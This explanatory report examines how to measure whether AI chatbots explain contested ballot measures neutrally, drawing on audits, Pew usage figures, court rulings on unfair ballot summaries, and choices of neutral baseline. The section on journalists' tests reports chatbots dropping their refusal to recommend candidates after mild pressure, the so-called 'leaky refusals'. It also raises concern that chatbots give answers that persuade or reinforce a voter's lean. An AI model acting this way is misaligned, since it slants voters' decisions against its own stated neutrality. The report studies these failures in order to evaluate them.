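# Measuring the neutrality of AI explainers on contested ballot measures

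## Ballot measures, their official explanations and AI explainers

A ballot measure is a proposed law or constitutional change that voters decide directly. In an initiative, citizens draft a proposal and collect signatures to put it on the ballot. In a referendum, voters approve or reject a law that a legislature has already passed. Legislatures can also send voters constitutional amendments and borrowing plans. Californians call every statewide measure a proposition. They had 14 to decide in November 2026, including a tax on billionaires' wealth and a voter identification measure, according to the news site IVN.

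Unlike most candidates, a ballot measure has no party label to guide voters who know nothing else about it, so the explanation they find matters a lot. That explanation increasingly comes from a chatbot, and it can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate.

### What the official guide contains

Before each statewide election, the California Secretary of State compiles a voter guide from several writers' work and sends it to voters' households. An initiative's sponsors or the Legislature write the full text of a measure. This text can run to dozens of pages of amended statute, and few voters read it.

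The state's Attorney General writes the title and a ballot summary of at most 100 words, along with a shorter version for the ballot itself. The Legislative Analyst, who heads a nonpartisan office that advises the Legislature, writes a longer impartial analysis that covers current law, what the measure would change and what a yes or no vote means. The same office estimates the fiscal effect on state and local government, and a short version of that estimate appears with the summary.

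The guide then presents arguments of up to 500 words each from supporters and opponents, and each side may rebut the other in up to 250 words. No official checks these texts for accuracy, and the guide states this.

An AI system that draws on the official guide is using both analysis and open advocacy. The summary can also be disputed, since the Attorney General is an elected politician and campaigns sometimes sue over the wording.

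### Two kinds of AI explainer

An AI explainer is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) used to explain to voters what a ballot measure does and what people argue about it. A briefing is the text it produces about one measure in response to one request.

Most voters who use an AI explainer use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answers from its training data and, usually, a web search it runs at the time. The search matters a great deal for ballot measures. Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* (2026) listed only three qualified propositions on April 3, so training data that ended that spring could not have included the full November ballot. A model trained on that data would have had to rely on search results, and campaigns know this. A New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *‘Who should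 I vote for?’* (2026) reported that strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

The other kind of explainer works only from a fixed set of documents. One example is BallotBot, a chatbot designed to give official information from the California Voter Guide. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested it with voters during the 2024 election. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies AI and persuasion, told the Times that election tools would ideally rely on a curated and verified database instead of the whole internet.

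Restricting an AI explainer to the voter guide would deal with bad sources, but the explainer would still have to choose which of the opponents' points to repeat, whether to put the measure's cost before or after its purpose, and whether to use a campaign's vocabulary.

### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use them daily. Far fewer use them for election information. The best figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports that 8% of adults in a Pew survey said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. The survey covered 5,273 adults and ran from October 12 to 18.

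The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the share as 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on deciding whom to vote for. The margin of error for this group is 5.7 percentage points. These purposes mostly concern candidates, so the share of adults who ask about ballot measures may be well under 8%.

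Polls that ask broader questions get higher figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) put the share of voters who would seek information from chatbots at 15%. In Verasight's April poll of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most 44% sometimes do.

These figures count only people who know they are consulting an AI system. Google also places AI-written summaries above its search results, and 60% of American adults say they read them, according to a Pew figure quoted in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Someone who searches for a proposition by number may get an AI summary without asking for one.

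### Accuracy, completeness, evenhandedness and advice

People who worry about chatbots and elections often have different concerns. It helps to separate four properties, because a briefing can have any one of them without the others.

A briefing is accurate if its factual claims are true. Suppose a measure would let a state borrow $10 billion to repair old school buildings. The state would repay $600 million a year from existing taxes for 30 years, or $18 billion in all. A briefing that gives the total repayment as $10 billion is inaccurate.

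Completeness means that the briefing contains what a voter needs to decide. For example, California's billionaire tax, Proposition 40, shared the ballot with two rivals, Propositions 41 and 42, and IVN explained that the tax would stand only if Proposition 40 beat both. If a briefing described the tax accurately but left this out, a voter who liked the tax might also have voted for a rival without knowing that this could cancel the tax.

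Evenhandedness means giving the two sides comparable treatment in the briefing's content, order and wording. A briefing on the school bond that develops four arguments for it and mentions one against in half a sentence is not evenhanded, even if all five arguments rest on true facts. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has adopted a similar goal. In a statement that the Times quoted, the company said it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor."

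Abstaining from advice means not telling the voter what to do. A briefing that describes both sides fairly still gives advice if it then tells a parent to vote yes. A chatbot can also decline to recommend a vote but describe the measure in a way that makes one choice seem clearly better.

Evenhandedness is the hardest of the four to check, because no single sentence need be wrong. Here are two descriptions of the same school bond:

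- The measure would repair old classrooms across the state without raising anyone's tax rate.
- The measure would add $10 billion to the state's debt and cost taxpayers $18 billion by the time the state pays it off.

Both sentences are true and would pass a fact-check. The first gives the benefit and reassures the reader about tax rates but omits repayment. The second gives the cost twice, as debt and as a total, and omits schools. They differ in framing, which is the choice of what to mention, in what order and in which words. Printing them together would help a good deal, but one would still have to come first, and $18 billion over 30 years sounds larger than $600 million a year, though the sum is the same.

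### What journalists found

Journalists who tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms mostly asked about candidates. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) describes an exception, in which David Brancaccio, a correspondent for the American radio programme, tested three chatbots on a California ballot. The companion story, *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), warned that people who ask chatbots about local elections may get misinformation, missing context or overly persuasive answers. The last of these is roughly a failure of evenhandedness. One reporter's ballot cannot show how common each problem is, or whether the persuasive answers favoured yes or no.

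Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a November test in which NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots about New York races. All five declined to recommend candidates at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, four of the five had listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative, but none had done so for the independent. The fifth, Gemini, gave no list to any of the three. A researcher who reviewed the transcripts called such answers "leaky refusals."

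The companies disputed what this means. OpenAI said that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists followed criteria in the prompts, and that in one week of September about 0.01% of American Claude conversations included requests for advice on who or what to vote for. OpenAI's objection about normal use is partly fair, because NPR used few prompts. But voters do keep asking in a similar way after a refusal. The Times described a Los Angeles Democrat whom Claude first turned down, then advised on the mayoral race after a more pointed question.

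Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot might select material that reinforces the way a voter was leaning, leaving the voter more confident but not necessarily better informed. If he is right, a committed voter may get quite a different briefing from someone who states no views.

Brazil has gone furthest in restricting chatbot voting advice. In March 2026 its Superior Electoral Tribunal, the court that runs the country's elections, banned it entirely. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) thinks this goes too far, because chatbots can reach people who would never open a party platform. Erikson prefers independent audits of the advice. Even under a ban on recommendations, a chatbot's explanations can still be unbalanced.

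### What the 2026 audits measured

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, ran one of the largest audits of the year. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, not including California, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 questions were about how to vote, including registration, identification and postal ballots. The researchers used official sources to write a full correct answer to each of these. A language model then flagged possible errors in the models' answers before seven analysts coded them against the correct ones.

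In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 89%, while four of the other models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%. The researchers ran each question only once. They chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results probably overstate the typical error rate.

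The remaining five questions for each state were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as claims about voting machines or noncitizen voting. The models usually refuted the claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. This part of the study comes closest to testing political slant, but it tests whether chatbots correct factual errors. Whether the school bond is worth $18 billion is a matter of judgment, and a chatbot that treated one side's view as an error would be failing to explain the measure neutrally.

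States United, an American organisation that works on election integrity, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on registration, dates, polling places, candidates and vote counting. Between autumn 2025 and early 2026, the share of answers with a verifiable error fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google. Yet when the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers. De la Fuente and colleagues found errors a few months later, but States United's second round covered three states and a narrower set of routine queries, which helps explain the difference.

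The States United researchers ran some Google searches from an account with a history of browsing sceptical material about elections, which might have shown whether the framing of answers changed with the reader. But Google had by then begun answering many election queries with only a list of links, and all 79 responses to that account took this form, so there was no wording to compare.

Both audits tested whether voters get correct and usable information about how to vote, but did not measure framing. A chatbot could score perfectly on either and still write lopsided briefings about every proposition on the ballot.

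The company Forum AI tested four chatbots for bias as well as accuracy and choice of sources, using more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of these criteria. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. If those were the answers that failed on accuracy, at least 54% failed only on bias or sourcing. The combined figure does not show how many of those were biased, or in which direction.

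## What courts count as an unfair ballot summary

American judges have been deciding for decades whether short explanations of ballot measures are fair. Elected officials write many of these explanations and often favor one side in the vote. The people who sue over them are usually campaigners with a strong motive to find fault. A judge who agrees with the campaigners has to point to particular words and explain the problem. The rulings therefore provide specific faults to look for in an AI explainer's briefing, including several that a fact-check would miss.

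Courts have ruled differently on similar wording. In 2024 Ohio's highest court let officials write that a redistricting measure would require a commission to "gerrymander", and in 2026 a Missouri judge removed "gerrymandered" from a summary. When using these decisions, it helps to know what test each court applied and how much freedom it gave officials.

### The legal tests

The Massachusetts constitution requires the Attorney General to write a "fair, concise summary" of every initiative. Justice Georges (2026), writing for the state's Supreme Judicial Court in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others*, explained that a fair summary cannot argue for a side or be "in any way one sided," and that it should leave voters knowing the main outlines of the measure. An error makes the summary unfair only if it is significantly misleading in the context of the whole proposal and likely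 to influence voters.

Missouri judges ask whether a summary is sufficient and fair. Roughly, a summary is insufficient if it leaves out something voters need to know and unfair if its wording favours a side, though judges often find both faults at once. When lawmakers write the summary, a statute also requires a "true and impartial" statement of the measure's purposes. The League of Women Voters, which filed a brief in one of the Missouri cases, notes that the language must not be intentionally argumentative or likely to create prejudice for or against the measure.

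Alaska and California also use the phrase "true and impartial." How demanding that standard is depends a lot on what a challenger has to prove. In California, a judge can order a change only on "clear and convincing proof" that the text is false, misleading or contrary to the elections code, according to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Californians for Voter ID, Yes on 39, et al. vs Weber* (2026).

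Ohio's test is probably the most forgiving of the four. The state constitution bars judges from striking ballot language unless it would "mislead, deceive, or defraud the voters." In *State ex rel. Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Bd.* (2024), the Supreme Court of Ohio's majority first asked whether voters could learn from the text what they were voting on, which requires accurate facts and no material omissions. It then asked whether the text amounted to a persuasive argument. The second question adds little to the first, because the court does not treat a statement as argument if it is accurate and concerns a subject in the measure. Under this rule, neither the school bond description about classrooms nor the one about debt would be an argument, though a judge might still object to what each leaves out.

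### How much freedom officials get

All these courts give officials some freedom, because describing a long measure in 100 words requires choosing what to include. California judges allow the Attorney General "considerable latitude." Ohio's Supreme Court leaves what it calls wordsmithing to the Ohio Ballot Board, the five-member body that writes the state's ballot text. Massachusetts judges also give the Attorney General's judgment some weight, but Georges wrote that deference "is not abdication."

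Missouri's appeal judges look more closely at ballot summaries. When nobody disputes the facts, they review the trial judge's legal conclusions afresh, as the Missouri Court of Appeals (2020) explained in a case about 16 related petitions. This rule governs how much they defer to the trial judge, not to the official who wrote the summary, but in practice it gives a challenger who loses at trial a real second chance.

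California's Proposition 5, from 2024, shows how much the standard can matter. It would have let voters pass certain local bonds with 55% of the vote instead of two-thirds. A taxpayers' group challenged the label printed on the ballot, and the trial judge ordered Attorney General Rob Bonta to add a clarification, according to Law Commentary's *California Ballot Proposition About Bond Measure Will Not Mislead Voters*. Bonta took the case to the California Court of Appeal, arguing that courts presume voters know current law, and won. The appeal court found the label accurate and thought a voter would understand it without reading anything else.

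A decision upholding a text therefore means that the challenger did not prove a fault, and the judge may not have thought the text was neutral. A presumption that voters know current law is a poor guide for an AI explainer, because many people who ask about a bond measure will not know how many votes such bonds currently need to pass. A briefing should give them that figure even if no court would require it.

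### What happens to a text that fails

Missouri judges can write a new summary. The supreme courts of Ohio and Idaho lack that power, so they send the text back to its writers. Ohio's court told the Ballot Board to fix two passages but declined to act as a "super ballot board" by dictating the words. Idaho's court gave officials about 24 hours to redraft (Guido, 2026, *Idaho Supreme Court rules state officials must re-write abortion initiative ballot statements*). Arizona's Supreme Court has ordered officials to cut a passage from a voter brochure.

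Massachusetts has the harshest remedy. Its judges cannot order a revision, and the constitution provides no way to replace a summary after voters have signed petitions that carry it. In the *Finfer* case, sponsors of an income tax cut had collected more than 85,000 signatures on forms that contained the summary but not the measure. The court kept the measure off the 2026 ballot because of a mistake in the summary, which the sponsors had not written.

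### Leaving out the main effect

In November 2024, Missouri voters added abortion rights to the state constitution. The next year, the legislature proposed an amendment to repeal those rights and allow abortion only in medical emergencies and cases of fetal anomaly, rape or incest, with a 12-week limit for rape and incest. Lawmakers wrote in their summary that the amendment would "guarantee" emergency care, "ensure" women's safety and "allow" abortions in the listed cases, but they did not mention the repeal. A voter who supported abortion rights could have read the summary and concluded that a yes vote would extend those rights.

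A trial judge, Daniel Green, found the summary insufficient and unfair and eventually approved a revision by the Secretary of State, Denny Hoskins. In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, et al* (2025), a three-judge panel decided that the revision still fell short and wrote its own. The judges put the repeal first and added the 12-week limit. They also changed a phrase about protecting children "from gender transition" to say that the amendment would "prohibit gender transition procedures for minors." The word "allow" stayed in, but it now came after the description of what the amendment would take away. ABC News' *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'* (2026) reported that voters rejected the measure in November 2026.

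A summary can also be unfair if it describes the main effect too vaguely for voters to tell its direction. Missouri's Amendment 5 would phase out the state income tax and make up the lost revenue with sales taxes. In the summary, lawmakers wrote that it would "modify" sales and use taxes. Jill Owens challenged the wording, lost in the trial court, and appealed to the Missouri Court of Appeals (2026). The judges held that voters needed to know that the amendment would expand the legislature's power to impose these taxes and suspend or remove constitutional limits on taxation, according to KCUR's *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language*. The new summary replaces "modify" with "authorize the expansion of."

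Judges disagree about how small an omission can be and still matter. Alaska's Ballot Measure 2 would repeal ranked-choice voting and open primaries, and both supporters and opponents of repeal sued over the state's summary. Smith (2026), in *Alaska Supreme Court affirms state's election ballot measure language, with one change*, reported that the justices rejected nearly all of their complaints but ordered the state to add that candidates for governor and lieutenant governor would run separately. The state had thought this too minor to include, but the repeal campaign had asked for it, and a lawyer for the other side called it a good change. Such agreement between opponents is decent evidence that a fact belongs in a briefing.

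Ohio's judges were more lenient about omissions. The 2024 measure would have created a 15-member redistricting commission, and no map could pass without votes from at least two members who belonged to neither major party. The ballot text left out this voting rule. The court said that including it might have helped but that its absence was immaterial.

The same judges objected when the board described only part of what the measure said about public participation. The measure would have banned private lobbying of the commission while requiring at least ten public hearings and an online portal for comments. The board wrote only that the measure would "limit the right of Ohio citizens to freely express their opinions" to the commission. In a 2012 case, the court had accepted ballot language that did not mention public participation. This time the board had raised the subject but left out the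 part that favoured the measure, and the majority held that this "drifted into argumentation." A test of AI briefings can use this distinction. A short briefing cannot cover every provision, but it should not give only the unattractive half of a provision it does cover.

### Getting an effect wrong

The error in the *Finfer* case came from turning legal categories into plain words. Massachusetts law divides personal income into three parts. Part A includes interest and dividends, Part B covers wages and most other income, and Part C covers gains from selling assets owned for more than a year. The initiative would have cut the rates on interest, dividends and Part B income from 5% to 4% by 2029. Its text did not mention Part C, but an existing statute ties the rate for most Part C income to the Part B rate, so the initiative would have cut that rate too.

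The Attorney General's summary described the Part B cut as a cut for income "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income." A tax lawyer would recognise this phrase as a definition of Part B, and the sponsors defended it as one. They argued that it couldn't mean capital gains would get no cut, because then it would also mean that interest and dividends would get none, and the summary had just listed a cut for those. The Attorney General argued that the summary at most left out a side effect. The court rejected both arguments because an ordinary voter would conclude that the tax on capital gains would stay the same.

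Georges treated this as worse than an omission. Public debate and the rest of the voter guide can supply what a summary leaves out, but they are unlikely to correct a definite statement in a text that voters take to be neutral. The Attorney General did not have to discuss side effects, but had to describe correctly any that the summary addressed. An error can matter a great deal even if nobody meant to help a side. This one may even have helped the measure among voters who dislike tax cuts for investors, and opponents sued over it.

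Idaho's ruling, on September 4, 2026, concerned a similar problem in how officials described current law. Proposition 1 would replace the state's strict abortion ban with a right to abortion before fetal viability, and after viability in a medical emergency. Officials had to write one sentence on the effect of a yes vote and one on a no vote. In the sentence on a no vote, they wrote that current law allows abortion when necessary to "protect the life" of the mother, while the statute says "prevent the death". The justices unanimously found that the paraphrase would suggest a broader exception. They also objected to "allow", because Idaho law makes nearly all abortions a felony and then makes exceptions. Officials had left out the felony penalties, as well as the time limit and the police report that the rape and incest exceptions require.

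In the yes statement, the officials promised "liability protections" for healthcare providers without saying that these would cover only the kinds of care in the initiative. They also left out rights to other reproductive care and to privacy. Each change was small, but those in the no statement all made the existing ban seem milder.

Missouri's appeal judges dealt with a plainer error in a summary of an initiative to keep public money out of private schools. KCUR reports that Hoskins told voters the initiative would end programmes giving direct aid to students with special educational needs. But the initiative contained an exception for disability services.

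### Loaded words

Missouri's legislature drew a new congressional map in 2025 to help Republicans win seven of the state's eight seats, and opponents petitioned for a referendum on it. Hoskins's summary called the old map "gerrymandered", said it "protects incumbent politicians" and claimed that the new one "better reflects statewide voting patterns." Hoskins's lawyers conceded that the description of the old map was argumentative and likely to prejudice voters. Missourinet (2026) reported that the judge removed all three phrases. The judge kept the claims that the new map is more compact and keeps more cities and counties together. Richard von Glahn, whose group organised the referendum, was not satisfied, because different districts had changed in different directions, which a statement about the whole map can hide even if it is accurate.

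Ohio's judges allowed a similar word, "gerrymander". The Ballot Board had voted 3–2 to say the new commission would be "required to gerrymander", even though the measure's own text included a ban on partisan gerrymandering. The measure required the share of districts favouring each party to stay within three percentage points of that party's share of recent statewide votes. If Republicans had won 55% of the two-party vote, for example, between 52% and 58% of districts would have to favour them. Other aims, such as keeping communities together, would come second.

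The majority consulted several dictionaries and concluded that "gerrymander" means to draw boundaries for the political advantage of an identifiable group, at the expense of neutral criteria. It added that the US Supreme Court had called a similar plan for proportional results a "bipartisan gerrymander." On this reading, the board's wording was accurate. It was also not an argument, since the measure was about drawing districts.

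Three of the seven justices dissented from this part of the decision. One of them, Justice Michael Donnelly, illustrated how accurate statements can still prejudice readers by listing facts about the majority. Its longer-serving members had earlier voted to accept maps that the court struck down as gerrymandered, and the governor who later appointed its fourth member had sat on the commission that drew them. Donnelly acknowledged that this list, though accurate and relevant, would push readers towards a poor view of the majority, and argued that the ballot language did the same to the measure. He also criticised the majority for judging phrases one at a time without considering the impression the whole text would leave.

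The dissent is a better guide than the majority opinion for testing a briefing. The majority found a meaning of "gerrymander" that fit the measure, but most voters understand the word to mean something unfair. The board could have said more plainly that the commission would have to match each party's share of districts to its share of the vote. Voters rejected the measure in November 2024, but separating the effect of the wording from everything else in the campaign would require experiments.

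In California's dispute over voter identification, the complaint came from the other political side. While sponsors of Proposition 39 were collecting signatures, its official title was "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements." *Voter ID Advocates Take California AG to Court Over Ballot Description* (Lucas, 2026) reported that Attorney General Bonta, a Democrat, replaced this for the ballot with "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification." The new wording was in bold capitals at the top.

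The campaign for Proposition 39 argued that the measure did not stop anyone from voting and only set rules for which ballots officials would count. Judge Jennifer Rockwell of the Sacramento court rejected this argument on August 6, 2026. The measure required in-person voters to show identification, and she reasoned that casting a ballot nobody will count is not voting in any useful sense. The campaign also pointed to the milder earlier title, which Rockwell called irrelevant because state law lets the two titles differ. She treated the complaint about "prohibitive framing" as a complaint about the measure itself.

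*Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the campaign appealed. Democracy Docket's *California Proposition 39 Ballot Language Challenge* (2026) lists the August denial as the latest event in the case. Voters rejected the measure in November, according to a CBS News projection (*California voters reject Proposition 39's proposed voter ID requirements*, 2026).

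Rockwell was probably right that the new title was accurate, but the old title was accurate too, and supporters and opponents would care which one was used. California judges do not have to decide which of two accurate titles is more neutral, but anyone testing an AI explainer has to make a similar judgment. Comparing accurate descriptions of the same measure is a good way to begin.

Positive words can be loaded too. Lucas reports that Virginia's Democratic legislature asked voters in April 2026 to adopt new congressional districts "to restore fairness". A state judge blocked the vote partly because of the wording, but the Virginia Supreme Court let it go ahead. The measure passed with 51% of the vote, and the same court later voided it because lawmakers had not followed the required procedure.

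### Putting minor provisions forward

Missouri's Amendment 4 would make it much harder for citizens to amend the state constitution. Its main change, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 4*, is that an amendment proposed by citizens would need approval in each congressional district as well as statewide. Lawmakers' summary emphasised public hearings, bans on foreign campaign spending and penalties for petition fraud. These are popular ideas, and a voter could easily have mistaken the measure for an anti-corruption law.

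Judge Green ordered those provisions out of the summary because they largely restated current law and did not reveal what the measure would do. In *Proposal targeting Missouri initiatives lowers penalties for fraud, foreign donations*, Keller (2026) reported the further problem that lawmakers were drawing attention to penalties their own proposal would reduce.

Rockwell reasoned similarly about Proposition 39. The campaign complained that Bonta's summary omitted a duty to keep accurate voter rolls and verify citizenship. Bonta replied that officials already had these duties and that the only new one was an annual report, which the summary did mention. The judge accepted this. In both states, then, the courts saw little need for a short summary to include provisions that change nothing. An AI explainer that goes through a measure clause by clause could easily give these provisions as much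 space as the main change.

### Treating one reading as settled

Arizona's Supreme Court decided two cases in 2026 about predictions in ballot explanations. One concerned Proposition 212, which would restrict the state's school vouchers and bar families who earn more than $150,000 a year. A Republican-controlled committee of lawmakers wrote the explanation for a brochure sent to every registered voter's home, and included a statement that the measure's sponsor could sue families and private schools that broke the new rules. Riley and Fischer (2026), in *Arizona Supreme Court rejects GOP-written Prop. 212 explanation*, reported that the justices unanimously ordered this statement cut.

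Chief Justice Ann Scott Timmer called the passage "argumentative, speculative, and non-neutral." The measure more likely gave the group only a right to go to court to enforce or defend the new law. Even if lawsuits against families were possible, that was one of several interpretations, and the lawmakers had picked an alarming one.

The other case concerned Proposition 144, a package of election changes that the Republican legislature put on the ballot. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes wrote that it "may make it harder to challenge election laws." Supporters sued, arguing that Fontes was not allowed to predict effects. A trial judge held that he could describe a potential impact, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed (Fischer, 2026, *Court OKs ballot language on election law initiative*).

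Two differences make the decisions easier to reconcile. Fontes wrote "may", while the lawmakers described the right to sue families as something the measure would create. The brochure text also had to be an impartial analysis, while Fontes had wide discretion over a 50-word description. Still, a supporter of Proposition 144 could fairly ask why those 50 words included a warning about its effects when Fontes had left out two provisions limiting voting to citizens. Two justices would have ordered a redraft because of that omission. The majority did not decide whether it was unfair, because it held that the supporters had no right to sue.

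### The objection that judges substitute their own emphasis

Missouri officials say the courts have gone too far. In Secretary of State Hoskins's first year and a half in office, judges rejected or rewrote the secretary's descriptions five times and lawmakers' summaries three times. Judges upheld none of the first versions from Hoskins's office that they ruled on. Hoskins accuses unelected judges of changing ballot language to match their own views. Attorney General Catherine Hanaway argues that voters elected lawmakers and the secretary of state to decide what matters most about a measure. In a statement published by Sun Times News (*Attorney General Hanaway issues statement on HJR 73's advance to 2026 ballot*), Hanaway also said there was "no legitimate reason" to replace the revised abortion summary.

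This complaint has some merit, because a judge who rewrites a summary also has to choose what to include, and no rule of law settles every choice. It fits Green's order on Amendment 4 best, since the provisions he removed were in the measure. In the abortion and income tax cases, however, officials had left out or obscured the amendment's main effect, which is hard to defend as a difference of emphasis.

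Party loyalty does not explain the rulings very well either. Green is a Republican, and so is Christopher Limbaugh, another trial judge who ordered changes to one of Hoskins's summaries. Hoskins's Republican predecessor won some of these cases. Among Democrats elsewhere, the Attorney General of Massachusetts lost in *Finfer*, while Bonta and Fontes won. Ryan Byrne of Ballotpedia told Lucas that "both sides tend to do this" when elected officials write the language.

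Hanaway's argument is much weaker for AI explainers because it depends on officials having been elected, and no one elects a chatbot to decide which part of a measure matters most. A test can therefore hold an AI briefing to a stricter standard than a deferential court would apply to an Attorney General's summary. But the objection does apply to whoever designs the test, since any list of a measure's main effects reflects someone's judgment. People on both sides should have a chance to dispute that list before scoring begins.

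### A checklist for AI briefings

These questions turn the faults above into checks on a briefing:

- Does the briefing give the measure's main legal effect, including any right or law it would repeal?
- Is the direction of each change clear, or do words such as "modify" and "reform" hide it?
- Are the stated effects correct under current law, including effects that come about through other statutes?
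- Does the briefing describe current law accurately, so that a reader knows what a no vote would keep?
- Has a paraphrase made a legal term broader or narrower than it is?
- If the briefing raises a provision, does it give both the attractive and the unattractive half?
- Does it use a word that one side would reject when a plainer one would do?
- Do minor provisions, or provisions that restate current law, come before the main change or take up more space?
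- Does it present a disputed reading or a prediction as certain?
- Taken together, do these choices favour one side, even if each would be acceptable alone?

The last question comes from Ohio, where the court weighs defects together as well as individually. Anyone applying the list should also note which side each fault helps. An AI explainer that makes many mistakes in both directions is inaccurate, but if it always makes current law sound milder than it is, as Idaho's officials did, it is biased.

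The rulings cannot show how neutral a briefing is, because a judge decides only whether a text falls below a legal minimum. Two summaries can both be lawful even if one is much more favorable to the measure. The minimum also depends on how much deference a court gives, so the same sentence might fail in Missouri and pass in Ohio. An official text that survived a lawsuit is therefore not automatically a safe baseline. Judges also do not usually measure what readers take from a text. In Georges, the court did not require proof that the error would change the result, and in Rockwell, the court relied partly on a dictionary to decide what voters would understand by "vote."

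The cases are also a skewed sample, because courts see only the texts that someone has the money and time to challenge. Most of these disputes were about statewide measures on abortion, taxes, schools or election rules. A misleading summary of a small town's water bond may never reach a judge. AI briefings are even harder to challenge in court. An official summary is a single public text, but an AI explainer can write a different briefing for every voter who asks, and the campaign that would object may never see it.

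## Choosing the neutral baseline

A judge can fault a ballot summary by comparing it with the measure until they find a serious error. Measuring how far a briefing leans, and towards which side, also requires a baseline, meaning a text, rule or group's judgement that the test treats as neutral. Testing the same briefing against two sensible baselines can produce opposite results.

For example, California's Proposition 33, a rent control measure from November 2024, would have repealed the Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act, a 1995 state law that limits local rent control, and stopped the state from imposing new limits. Costa-Hawkins exempts single-family homes and housing built since February 1995 from local rent control, and generally lets landlords set the rent for a new tenant, as the Legislative Analyst explained in the California Secretary of State's *Expands Local Governments' Authority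 to Enact Rent Control on Residential Property*. Voters rejected the proposition, with 39.98% voting yes.

The Analyst expected that some renters in controlled homes would pay less if the measure passed. This is the one clear benefit in the analysis, which also lists five drawbacks: higher rents for some people in uncontrolled homes, fewer homes to rent, lower values for rental property, less property tax revenue and more expense for local governments. The Analyst also expected some renters to move less often, which could be good or bad.

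A briefing that gives three benefits and three costs is balanced under a rule of equal space, but it leans towards yes compared with the Analyst's list. If citizens who had studied the measure thought that its benefits mattered most, the same briefing would lean towards no by their standard.

### The official text

The official title, summary and analysis are the easiest baseline to obtain. Their writers have legal and fiscal expertise, and campaigns have had a chance to challenge the wording in court. A tester who uses these texts also can't be accused of writing the baseline to suit a favourite model.

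Courts have found many official texts unfair, and even a careful one contains judgements. The Analyst wrote that rents are high because California "does not have enough housing" for everyone who wants to live there. That may well be right, but it is close to the No campaign's view of the problem. In the arguments that the California Secretary of State printed in the same guide, the measure's supporters blamed "billionaire corporate landlords." A briefing that reported both explanations would depart from the official analysis and might be fairer.

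Other departures from the official wording are mistakes. Proposition 33's official title was "Expands local governments' authority to enact rent control on residential property." The plain-language explainer *Prop 33 (2024)* asks whether to repeal Costa-Hawkins "so local governments can regulate rents." A reader could conclude that local governments have no such power now, when about a quarter of Californians already live in places with local rent control. By contrast, the title of Ballotpedia's page, *California Proposition 33, Prohibit State Limitations on Local Rent Control Initiative (2024)*, puts the limit on the state first, which is just as accurate as the official title. A score based on distance from the official wording would penalise both the explainer and the Ballotpedia title. The official text is therefore a good baseline for a measure's legal effects but a poor one for emphasis.

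### Equal space for each side

A tester can avoid relying on officials by giving each side the same number of words. This rule is easy to check, and the tester doesn't have to judge which side is right.

Switzerland gives both sides about the same space in the red booklet that the federal government sends to every voter before a national vote. About 88% of voters consulted the booklet before the September 2017 votes, according to Swissinfo's *User guide for direct democracy undergoes revamp*. Critics of government policy had long complained about getting too little room. Under the old design, the committee behind an initiative or referendum had one page, or about 1,800 characters. Since September 2018, the committee and the Bundesrat, Switzerland's seven-member federal government, have each had about 2,500 characters.

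The Federal Chancellery's *Gestaltungskonzept Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* puts the government's arguments first in the short summary and the committee's first in the detailed pages. When the Chancellery showed the design to a group of voters, most thought equal space would be fair. Votes that the constitution requires automatically have no committee on the other side, so for these the Chancellery set aside a page and a half for the debates in parliament.

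The Swiss voting booklet is not meant to be neutral throughout, and it includes the government's own voting recommendation. *Behördenkommunikation vor Abstimmungen* (Bundesrat, 2024) notes that Swiss courts require objectivity, which is not the same as neutrality. The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976, droit-bilingue.ch translation) requires the government to take account of significant minorities and allows it to change or reject committee statements that are defamatory or blatantly false. The Bundeskanzlei (2026) also tells Swiss officials not to mention advantages without disadvantages.

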